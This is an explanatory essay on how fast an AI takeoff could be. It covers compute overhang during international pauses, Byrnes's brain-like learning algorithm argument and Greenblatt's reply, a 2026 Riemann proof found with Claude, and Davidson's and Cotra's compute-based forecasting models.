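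Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) gives much larger figures for the speedup. The title compares the accumulated compute to flammable material stacked up inside a city by people trying to control a fire. Under Plan A, compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. What would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

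Gan's rule, under which research speed rises with the square root of compute, gives a 100-fold speedup for 2040, which shortens the year to about four days. Neither rule has been tested over anything like a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A 90-day training run would have to finish in 13 minutes to keep pace with that increase, but it couldn't, because training consists of many steps that depend on one another. Waiting for such runs would probably become the main limit long before research was hundreds of times as fast. The shorter extrapolation to 2033 is more believable, and even an explosion lasting weeks would be hard to supervise.

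Accumulated compute could also make the pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader when both agree to stop. If it secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both sides instead comply for two years, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower's compute has grown 16-fold and it could catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would then have less than half as much time to discover the cheating and respond.

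Faster detection requires more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 19 of the pause, and monitoring strict enough to deter cheating then costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, this would happen in month 11. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases. The dates aren't forecasts, because the values the two countries place on winning and on avoiding catastrophe are made up for the example. But whenever compute grows during a pause, the warning time keeps getting shorter.

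### Destroying chips or not building them

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolved. It considers this less important if one country slows down alone, since a rival could catch up in about a year. Companies would meanwhile use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety. Those uses make a pause more affordable and perhaps more worthwhile, but don't remove the overhang, because a company could move the chips back to training at short notice.

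Plan A proposes making the compute easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the rival country to keep running. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers.

Forethought doubts that this threat is credible. Detection might take days, and by then an intelligence explosion could be over. A country that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own data centers in return, along with the chip factories and robots that could replace them. By the 2030s these might make up most of its economy, and it would lose them without improving its chances in the race. Nuclear deterrence works because each side prefers not to strike, but this scheme requires a country to strike when it has strong reasons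 not to.

The simpler option is to limit how many chips exist. Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centers and chip factories first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. There would be less compute to seize or divert, and breaking an agreement would do less damage. But this approach has serious disadvantages. More compute lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, which are probably easier to supervise than smaller models with hidden reasoning. Software is also much easier to steal than a data center, so secret projects would benefit more from software progress than from hardware progress.

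Some proposed limits are milder. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would have countries use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the plan might extend these permits to consumer chips if production looked likely to roughly double, or require manufacturers to redesign those chips so that nobody could train AI on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes methods for finding existing AI chips and placing them under supervision.

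If compute doubled every year, there would still be 32 times as much after five years, compared with about 1,000 times if it doubled every six months. In Gan's model, the slower doubling means research would restart at about 6 times its earlier speed instead of 32 times. Governments could reduce the jump further by limiting training runs and raising the limit each year. That would work after a planned restart, but not after a collapse, because nobody would be enforcing the limit.

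Forethought's best argument for limiting chips early is that this choice is easier to reverse than letting compute accumulate. If slow progress through software turned out to be unsafe, governments could allow more data centers, though construction would take time. If governments had instead let compute accumulate and then found that they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to persuade owners to tear down immensely valuable data centers.

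## The prospect of a much more efficient learning algorithm

Limits on chips would do little to slow AI if training the most capable systems took only a handful of them. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that somebody will find a learning algorithm very different from the ones behind language models, and that a small group could then build superintelligence within about two years on fairly ordinary hardware. ("Foom" is an old nickname for an extremely fast takeoff.) He argues that the human brain, a product of evolution, proves that a compact, general learning algorithm exists, and that the world already has an overhang of computing power, far more than he thinks such an algorithm needs.

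### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes thinks most human intelligence comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it starts out almost blank and learns in much the same way throughout. Someone who doubts this can apply the argument to the whole brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. People with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savanna.

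Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a program with any practical use. So it seems hard to deny that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Language models might still reach the same level by another route. Byrnes believes they never will, but he doesn't argue for this in the post.

He guesses that a brain-like AI could learn and think at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics card. He also expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than leading language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method would need around 2 × 10^22. Researchers would probably have at least ten high-end data-center chips. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, ten chips would finish training in about 23 days, which roughly matches his guess of a couple of weeks. A thousand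 chips could finish in under six hours if the work could be split across that many.

These figures depend on opinions about what the brain computes, so they are no more certain than estimates of the brain's computing power. If they are roughly right, the overhang is very large. Byrnes expects that when the first human-level AI appears, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. Tens of thousands of groups could train one from scratch, and governments couldn't find them all by tracking large data centers.

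### Why the last stretch might be short

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, and Byrnes estimates that takeoff would last 0–2 years. At the low end, a single training run would get all the way to superintelligence. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, involves millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

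Byrnes's main reason, apart from the simplicity of the algorithm, is that brains don't learn by imitation the way language models do. Language models copy human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, leaves them stuck near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language that nobody had taught them. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, especially next to language models. By the time it could do valuable work that they couldn't, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle he can think of. Developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies and merge what they learned.

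He compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

Most forecasts of a sharp takeoff depend on AI doing AI research, but this one doesn't. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

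Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. If 2 million person-years of work remain, 10,000 researchers would need 200 years, so takeoff can be fast only if AI does nearly all the work. If only 30 person-years remain, 30 people can finish in a year without AI's help. AI might still speed up the end of that year, but Byrnes thinks an AI good enough to do so would already be extremely capable in every other field, so the important part of takeoff would be over.

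Byrnes also doubts that anyone would sell the new AI, or even use it much, before it became superintelligent. Training would be cheap enough not to need revenue, and engineers could make the system much better in the time it took to prepare a product. So the world economy would not go through Christiano's four-year doubling before superintelligence arrived. A developer with a long lead and good secrecy could slow down on purpose, but he expects this to lengthen takeoff by months at best.

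The estimate of 0–30 person-years depends partly on its starting point, which he sets at when the new method can do impressive things that language models can't. Language models keep improving, and the better they get, the closer to superintelligence the new method has to be before anyone finds it impressive. His forecast could therefore come true even if the new method had improved gradually for many years beforehand.

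### How lucky evolution was

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem for the common argument that engineers should be able to build intelligence because blind natural selection did. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a trillion.

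Even if evolution was lucky to find the brain's algorithm, the brain shows that such an algorithm exists. But the objection gives us less reason to expect researchers to find it soon. Kulveit's imaginary magic spell is only 128 bits long, yet people could search for ages without finding it. The difficulty of the search affects the date of takeoff more than its speed, because Byrnes's 0–2 years begin after researchers have done most of the searching. Unlike natural selection, researchers can also examine a working brain.

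Convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent arrive at similar abilities, partly answers Shulman and Bostrom's objection. Octopuses solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. People would be here to think about evolution even if octopuses had stayed as simple as clams, so octopus intelligence is evidence that flexible learning evolves fairly easily once animals have neurons. It doesn't rule out an extremely unlikely step before the two lines separated, and no second species has developed science. Hanson's result on the timing of unlikely steps is more useful for the change from ape to human.

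Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence remove the problem. If people should favor hypotheses under which more observers exist, the hypothesis that intelligence arises on one planet in a thousand gets a billion times the weight of the hypothesis that it arises on one in a trillion. Philosophers disagree about this rule. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection loses all or a moderate part of its force, depending on which theory is right.

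Natural selection also builds things in small steps, each of which has to be useful when it appears. A commenter on Byrnes's post took this to mean that the brain's algorithm consists of many separately useful parts, so a partial copy should be partly useful. Another reader compared copying the brain to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. By this analogy, brain-like AI could arrive suddenly even though brains evolved gradually. Which view fits better depends on whether researchers build simpler working learners along the way or mainly copy parts of the brain.

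### How efficient the first version would be

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in a comment on the post. His case for a slower takeoff doesn't require language models to lead to superintelligence. He expects a weaker version of any method to come first, and developers to make up for its inefficiency with a huge amount of hardware. He thinks somebody should be able to automate large parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

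Byrnes challenged believers in a smooth takeoff to name something that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt answers that the first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that researchers would take a while to close this gap in efficiency. Byrnes expects the roughly 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain to help them close it quickly, once they understand in outline how the brain works. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. He adds that modern language models took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

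He also reads the history of Go differently. Programs spent many years within the human range, and those that relied on imitation and human rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's skill by 2–4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman 7.5 would then take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that matches top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take about 38,000 times the compute. Greenblatt equates two years of recent progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, or 20-fold a year. If that continued, the improvement would take one to two years with AlphaZero's gains per tenfold increase, and three and a half years with gains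 of 1.2 standard deviations.

A large hardware overhang changes the calculation. If the first human-level system fills the world's largest cluster, a 300-fold increase has to come from new chips and better algorithms. But if the system runs on ten chips, any company with 3,000 can supply the increase immediately.

So the dispute depends mostly on how inefficient the first good version is. Byrnes expects researchers to make the method efficient while it still looks irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. That seems plausible for a small group. But companies with huge clusters have a strong incentive to try a promising method at large scale before anyone has perfected it, which favors Greenblatt's view.

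Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation, or with language models, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes doubts that this would work. He argues that a person who automatically repeated whatever others said in a given situation would probably learn less, since noticing that a remark makes no sense is part of understanding it. He compares today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt accepts the comparison for the sake of argument, but says it implies a very different scenario from a brain in a basement. Language models would do a large share of human work first, and then a new method would overtake the best people within a year or two using vast computational resources.

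He expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of around a decade. He puts about a 3% chance on the classic scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He puts about a 10% chance on a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility. His range for the length of takeoff overlaps with Byrnes's 0–2 years, but they disagree more sharply about how much hardware it will take and whether people will see it coming.

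### What language models suggest about the next method

During the exchange, Byrnes asked what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of. He gave his own answer the next year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He estimates that, apart from the adoption of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold. He relies largely on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could reproduce less than a tenfold gain in small experiments, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

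Byrnes takes this as mild evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available hardware and data. If the next method follows the same pattern, there will be no long series of improvements to slow takeoff.

However, a method can be near its best efficiency long before it produces very capable systems. Language models also needed far more compute, better data, ways to handle long texts, and training that taught them to reason, and all this took years. Byrnes replies that brain-like AI would need little compute and wouldn't get its abilities from training data, so researchers could test ideas much faster. Greenblatt's disagreement is largely with this claim, and the history of language models can't settle it.

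### What the Riemann proof changes

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a much better learning algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that people rarely overlook an extremely profitable invention for many years, though it happened with wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple, since many proofs look elegant once they are found.

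On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters had put the likely date of a proof at 2035 a week earlier, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof covers only six weeks.

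The speed supports part of Byrnes's argument. A problem can go unsolved for more than 160 years and then be solved within weeks, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm so far is weak evidence that one can't be found soon.

It's less clear that the missing idea was simple. In his announcement, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new, but he also says that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. He expects others to simplify it massively. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines within days. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the original was unnecessary, so much of the reduction may have come from cutting material that the proof never needed rather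 than from progress towards a simple core. The 76,000-line version is still nothing like the elegant proof that Byrnes had in mind.

The way Alpöge found the proof also makes one of Byrnes's predictions now look wrong, at least in mathematics. *Foom & Doom 1* groups language models with search engines and programming tools, and predicts that they will never be good enough to work as autonomous researchers like people. Alpöge did steer the work towards the right ideas, but by his account Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

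If language models can find ideas that people have missed, they may find the new learning algorithm too. Yudkowsky reacted to the proof by saying that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Byrnes had considered whether language models would find the algorithm, but wasn't sure it mattered, because he was mainly concerned with what would happen afterwards. But language models could bring the discovery forward from his rough range of 5 to 25 years, and could also shorten what follows. If 1,000 copies of a language model each did the work of one researcher, they would do 30 person-years of work in 11 days, not counting the time needed for experiments. However, a world with AI researchers that good would already be very different from the one Byrnes describes, and the new method would be a smaller improvement on what people were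 using.

Testing a learning algorithm is also harder than checking a proof. Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding it, but researchers have to train a network to see whether a learning algorithm works. Even then, a good result in a small network may not carry over to a large one.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that similar leaps in AI research may come soon, and observes that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. Byrnes had expected that the competence that made AI excellent at AI research would extend to every other field. If the order Snider describes also holds for AI research, self-improvement could matter a great deal before any system has that general competence. Byrnes's reason for treating self-improvement as an afterthought would then no longer apply.

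Two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) wrote in *My AGI safety research* that his main concern was the same as in 2019, and that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. The proof doesn't refute this. Earlier in 2026 he had argued that language models do best where they can learn from plenty of human work and a program can check the results, which describes mathematics very well. He still thought that people could figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never would, but he found it hard to predict concretely what future models would be unable to do.

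## Measuring the evolutionary gap in computing power

If nobody finds a radically better learning algorithm, developers will have to reach human level by scaling up and improving existing methods. Tom Davidson modeled that case in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Some of the evidence about the distance comes from evolution. Scaling and better algorithms set the speed, and an overhang lets developers cover part of the distance quickly.

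Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts AI as able to do a task if organizations could profitably hand it over after at most a year of adjustments. He starts at 20% of tasks because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, while AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the world. His main forecast stops at human level.

### From a chimpanzee's brain to a human one

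By Davidson's figures, a human brain has about three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons, as a chimpanzee's. If synapses correspond roughly to a network's parameters, the equivalent step in AI is a model with three times as many parameters. Under the usual scaling rule, developers would also train it on three times as much data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so they would need 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute.

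A ninefold increase in effective compute takes about 11 months if compute grows tenfold a year, and 19 months if it grows fourfold. So even someone who completely accepts the hominid argument should expect a takeoff by this route to last a year or two.

An overhang can change that. Suppose a developer's largest training run so far has used only a tenth of the chips it could get. The next run can use ten times the compute, which is more than enough to cover the whole distance, so takeoff lasts only as long as that run does. In general, if the distance is G factors of ten, the overhang is H factors of ten, and effective compute grows by g factors of ten a year,

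time in years = (G − H) / g

| Distance in effective compute | Fourfold growth a year | The same, with a tenfold overhang | Tenfold growth a year | The same, with a tenfold overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 19 months | One training run | 11 months | One training run |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 6.6 years | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 100 million times | 13 years | 12 years | 8 years | 7 years |

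An overhang just large enough to close a ninefold gap in computing power would close only about a quarter of a 10,000-fold gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Takeoff could therefore be over in weeks only if people who worry about overhang and people who expect a small gap are both at least partly right, so the two groups are worried about the same scenario.

Ninefold is only a rough measure of the distance. Davidson suggests that chimpanzees might be unable to do 20% of human tasks even if evolution had optimized them for it, a condition he includes because Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for such work. If so, AI would pass the 20% mark somewhere above the chimpanzee level and would need less than a ninefold increase to reach human level. If chimpanzees optimized for human tasks could do much more than 20% of them, the increase would be more than ninefold.

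He also points out that people spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do, so the human advantage in learning compute is three- to sixfold. At tenfold growth a year, closing that gap takes six to nine months. Yudkowsky, however, argues that hominid brains became better organized as well as larger. If better organization was worth another factor of three, the gap is 27-fold and takes about 17 months to close. None of these adjustments shortens the estimated takeoff to days or lengthens it to a decade.

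### What brain size can tell us

The chimpanzee comparison depends on bigger brains being better, which is roughly true across many kinds of animals. Honeybees have about 1 million neurons, frogs 16 million, pigeons 310 million, dogs 2 billion, chimpanzees 28 billion and humans 86 billion. Christiano once described the sequence as insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, with each step worth roughly a factor of ten. A network ten times larger, trained on ten times more data, needs 100 times the compute, so if compute grew tenfold a year, AI would climb one of these steps every two years. The step from chimpanzees to humans is only about half as long as the others on a logarithmic scale.

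Elephants complicate comparisons based on neuron counts. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, found about 257 billion in an African elephant, three times as many as in a human. The usual answer is that nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and that an elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a human's.

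This answer would be more convincing if people had decided to count only the cortex before they knew about elephants. It also fits whales poorly. By one count, a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than a person has, yet pilot whales have no technology, although they also lack hands, live in water and have evolved for other things. Neuron counts from distant species therefore give at best a loose idea of ability, and a forecast that used elephants and whales as anchors would be meaningless.

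Comparisons among primates are safer. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, the number of neurons rises nearly in proportion to brain mass, and a human brain has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. This fits the view that people are scaled-up apes, and it makes the threefold difference in brain size a reasonable first guess at what separates humans from apes. It doesn't show that size is the only difference, because a neuron count doesn't show how the neurons are connected.

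Davidson also uses differences among people. In the data he cites, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Tripling brain size takes between 11 and 12 successive increases of 10%, which would add nearly 60 points. A tenfold increase would add about 120, which he thinks would be enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Training a network ten times larger would require 100 times the compute if its training data grew in proportion, but only ten times if training lasted as long as a human upbringing whatever the network's size.

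Davidson rightly calls this extrapolation heroic. Healthy adult brains differ in size by tens of percent, not by factors of ten, and part of the correlation may come from things like childhood nutrition that affect brain size and test scores separately. The IQ scale is a ranking of people, so it isn't clear what 120 points above the average person would mean.

### Why Davidson's distance is longer

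Evidence from biology suggests that AI would need 10 to 100 times more compute to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times more, with anything from 10 to 100 million times possible. His estimate is higher mainly because of evidence from AI itself. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that AI would need two more improvements of that size to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies about 90,000 times more compute. On language benchmarks, scaling trends suggested that models would solve some tests with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and real jobs vary more than tests do.

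The arguments from brains all rank minds on a single scale from stupid to clever. This works fairly well for chimpanzees and people, who are good at similar things, but AI has a much stranger mix of strengths. It can read more than anyone could in a lifetime, never gets tired, and learns especially well when somebody can check the answer. These advantages could let it do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson mentions that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing all of them.

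The best reason to trust the evidence from AI over the evidence from apes is that AI doesn't fall at any particular point between a chimpanzee and a person. The Riemann proof strengthens this reason, because an AI that can outpace a mathematician on the most famous problem in mathematics still can't do many ordinary jobs.

However, most jobs consist of tasks that depend on one another, and companies usually need years to reorganize work so that a machine can take over part of it. If takeoff lasts only a few years, they won't have time. AI may then have to be almost good enough to replace all of the work before it can replace a fifth of it without such changes. Davidson shortens his estimate a little for this reason.

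Davidson also considers whether the human jump is evidence of a sudden breakthrough that his model would miss. To get around Christiano's reply, he imagines that evolution had selected for speed all along. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by a fluke, people, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. Speed jumps enormously even though evolution is still selecting for the same thing. Davidson estimates that an observation like that would be two or three times as likely if AI research is prone to such jumps. Someone who gave that possibility a 20% chance would then raise it to between 33% and 43%. But this history is imaginary, and Davidson changes his own forecast only slightly.

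### How fast developers cover the distance

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar, and the money spent on the run. Davidson splits the money into the world's total spending on AI chips and the share of those chips that one run uses. This share is the overhang in his model. In 2023 he thought that the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 only a factor of 10 to 100 would be left.

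In the simplest version of the model, AI doesn't contribute to research. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year while companies are tripling the share of chips that go into the largest training run. Once that share can't rise further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 factors of ten, a year. If the rising share covers one of the four factors of ten, the other three take about 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. If the distance is only two factors of ten, the same calculation gives two to three years.

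In this model, companies need time to use the overhang because they have to raise the money, buy or rent the chips and connect them. The share grows threefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two years. This gradual increase is more realistic than the immediate jump in the table above, and it is one reason very short takeoffs are rare in Davidson's results.

The full model adds delays in research and investment, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years, and then lets AI do part of the research, which shortens it to about 5. If AI can do a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast. AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people did, which speeds up research further until the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Under Davidson's guess about how serious these bottlenecks are, research can go at most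 1/(1 − x)³ times as fast.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Smallest speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The values in the two columns are similar at the start of takeoff and differ widely near the end, so the model's forecasts are least certain for the months just before AI reaches human level. Later models of AI doing AI research focus on those months.

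### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. He used his judgment to adjust these results for things the model leaves out, such as sudden breakthroughs and delays in deployment. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gave a probability of about 10% to a takeoff of less than three months, 25% to less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten.

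Davidson's median takeoff time depends on which tasks he uses to measure it. He expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, it may already be doing 40% of research. If he instead measures from when AI can do 20% of research tasks to when it can do all of them, his median rises from three years to five.

Much of the chance of a very short takeoff comes from simulation runs in which human-level AI is fairly easy to build. If it needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, the gap from 20% to 100% is at most 1,000-fold. Companies will also reach the 20% mark sooner, while still using a small share of the world's chips, so they will have more of the overhang left. Davidson's central estimate is that human-level AI needs 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Lowering this to 10^31 raises the chance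 of a takeoff shorter than a year from 25% to 40%.

Takeoffs longer than ten years mostly require the opposite assumption, that human-level AI would have taken at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The gap in computing power can then be very large, and companies may have used up the easy gains before they start to close it.

Davidson said his probabilities were still changing a great deal, so the difference between 20% and 25% means little. The ranking of the inputs is more useful. A forecaster arguing for a takeoff of weeks has to defend a short distance, a large unused share of chips, or a lot of research by AI before the takeoff period begins, and preferably all three.

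### Cotra's biological anchors

Davidson took his framework from Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the methods of 2020. She used several comparisons with biology and gave each a weight. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI lists these central estimates:

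| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes while a person grows up | 10^28, after an adjustment | 5% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, trained the way people trained networks in 2020 | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

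The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

*Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by Scott Alexander, explains how the two extremes were calculated. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^24 operations. At 2020 prices, these would have cost about $10 million. Cotra raised the figure to 10^28 because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones, and because somebody would probably have built such an AI already if it were that cheap. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations per animal per second, treating the average animal as a nematode worm because most animals are tiny. The product, 10^41 operations, would have cost a trillion trillion dollars.

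The evolution figure counts the computation done by animals' neurons but not their environment, so it may not be the upper limit it is often taken to be. Developers who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have to simulate an environment too, and Cotra grants that this would take much more computing power than storing text or running a video game.

The heavily weighted middle anchor also depends on evolution, though less obviously. The compute needed for training depends on what Cotra calls the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. This might be a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning new skills as efficiently as people do, because natural selection could act on that ability only through how an animal fared over its life. Lengthening the horizon from minutes to years multiplies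 the compute by many thousands, and Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

### Dates more than speed

The anchors estimate the total compute needed to reach transformative AI, whereas takeoff speed depends on the ratio between the compute needed for two levels of ability. If every anchor were 1,000 times higher and compute grew tenfold a year, transformative AI would arrive three years later, but tripling both a network's size and its training data would still require only nine times the compute. The anchors affect takeoff speed only indirectly, by limiting how large the ratio can be and how much of the overhang companies will have used.

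The evolution anchor can be broken up, however, to estimate how much of the computation took place after our ancestors split from chimpanzees 6 million years ago. Suppose that about 500,000 of these ancestors were alive at any time, and that their brains averaged half the computing power of a modern human brain. Together they would have performed about 5 × 10^34 operations, one part in 2 million of evolution's total. This appears to strongly support Yudkowsky's claim that most of the work was done by the time apes appeared.

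But nearly all of the total comes from worms and other small animals, most of which contributed nothing to human brains, so the ratio would be far less extreme if one could count only the computation that helped produce those brains. Even 5 × 10^34 FLOP is more than a billion times the compute used to train GPT-4. The last stretch was short compared with all of evolution, but the calculation doesn't show that it would be short for a company.

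### Yudkowsky's criticism

Cotra's median date was about 2050. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner and rejected her whole method. He agreed that the compute needed for human-level AI probably lies somewhere between the amount used in one human childhood and the amount used in all of evolution, but the unadjusted estimates of those two amounts differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Covering that range would take 17 years if compute grew tenfold a year and 28 years if it grew fourfold.

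His deeper objection is that developers don't build AI by repeating the computation biology did. They use whatever methods exist at the time, and a new method can change the compute requirement by an amount that no trend captures. In one of his examples, somebody in 2006 could have estimated how much compute it would take to beat the best Go players with 2006 methods, but the estimate would have been useless for predicting 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won with different ones. Alexander compares using the anchors to the reasoning of a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will do so once they can build ships as big as the moon.

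Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set bounds on when AI will arrive. This is a fair defense of the evolution anchor. If compute keeps growing, developers should eventually be able to match even a wasteful search, unless simulating the environment, which the anchor leaves out, takes an enormous amount of compute. A bound is less useful to anyone who needs to know whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

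For takeoff speed, the criticism applies most to Davidson's assumption that better algorithms act like extra compute. A new method that is 1,000 times as efficient would eliminate three of his four factors of ten at once. Byrnes expects something like this, but Davidson's model doesn't include it.

### How the anchors have fared

Cotra (2022) recalls that in 2020 she estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. She later moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander examines why even the revised dates came to seem late. He finds that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in their forecast of algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI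 measured an improvement of 200%, a tripling.

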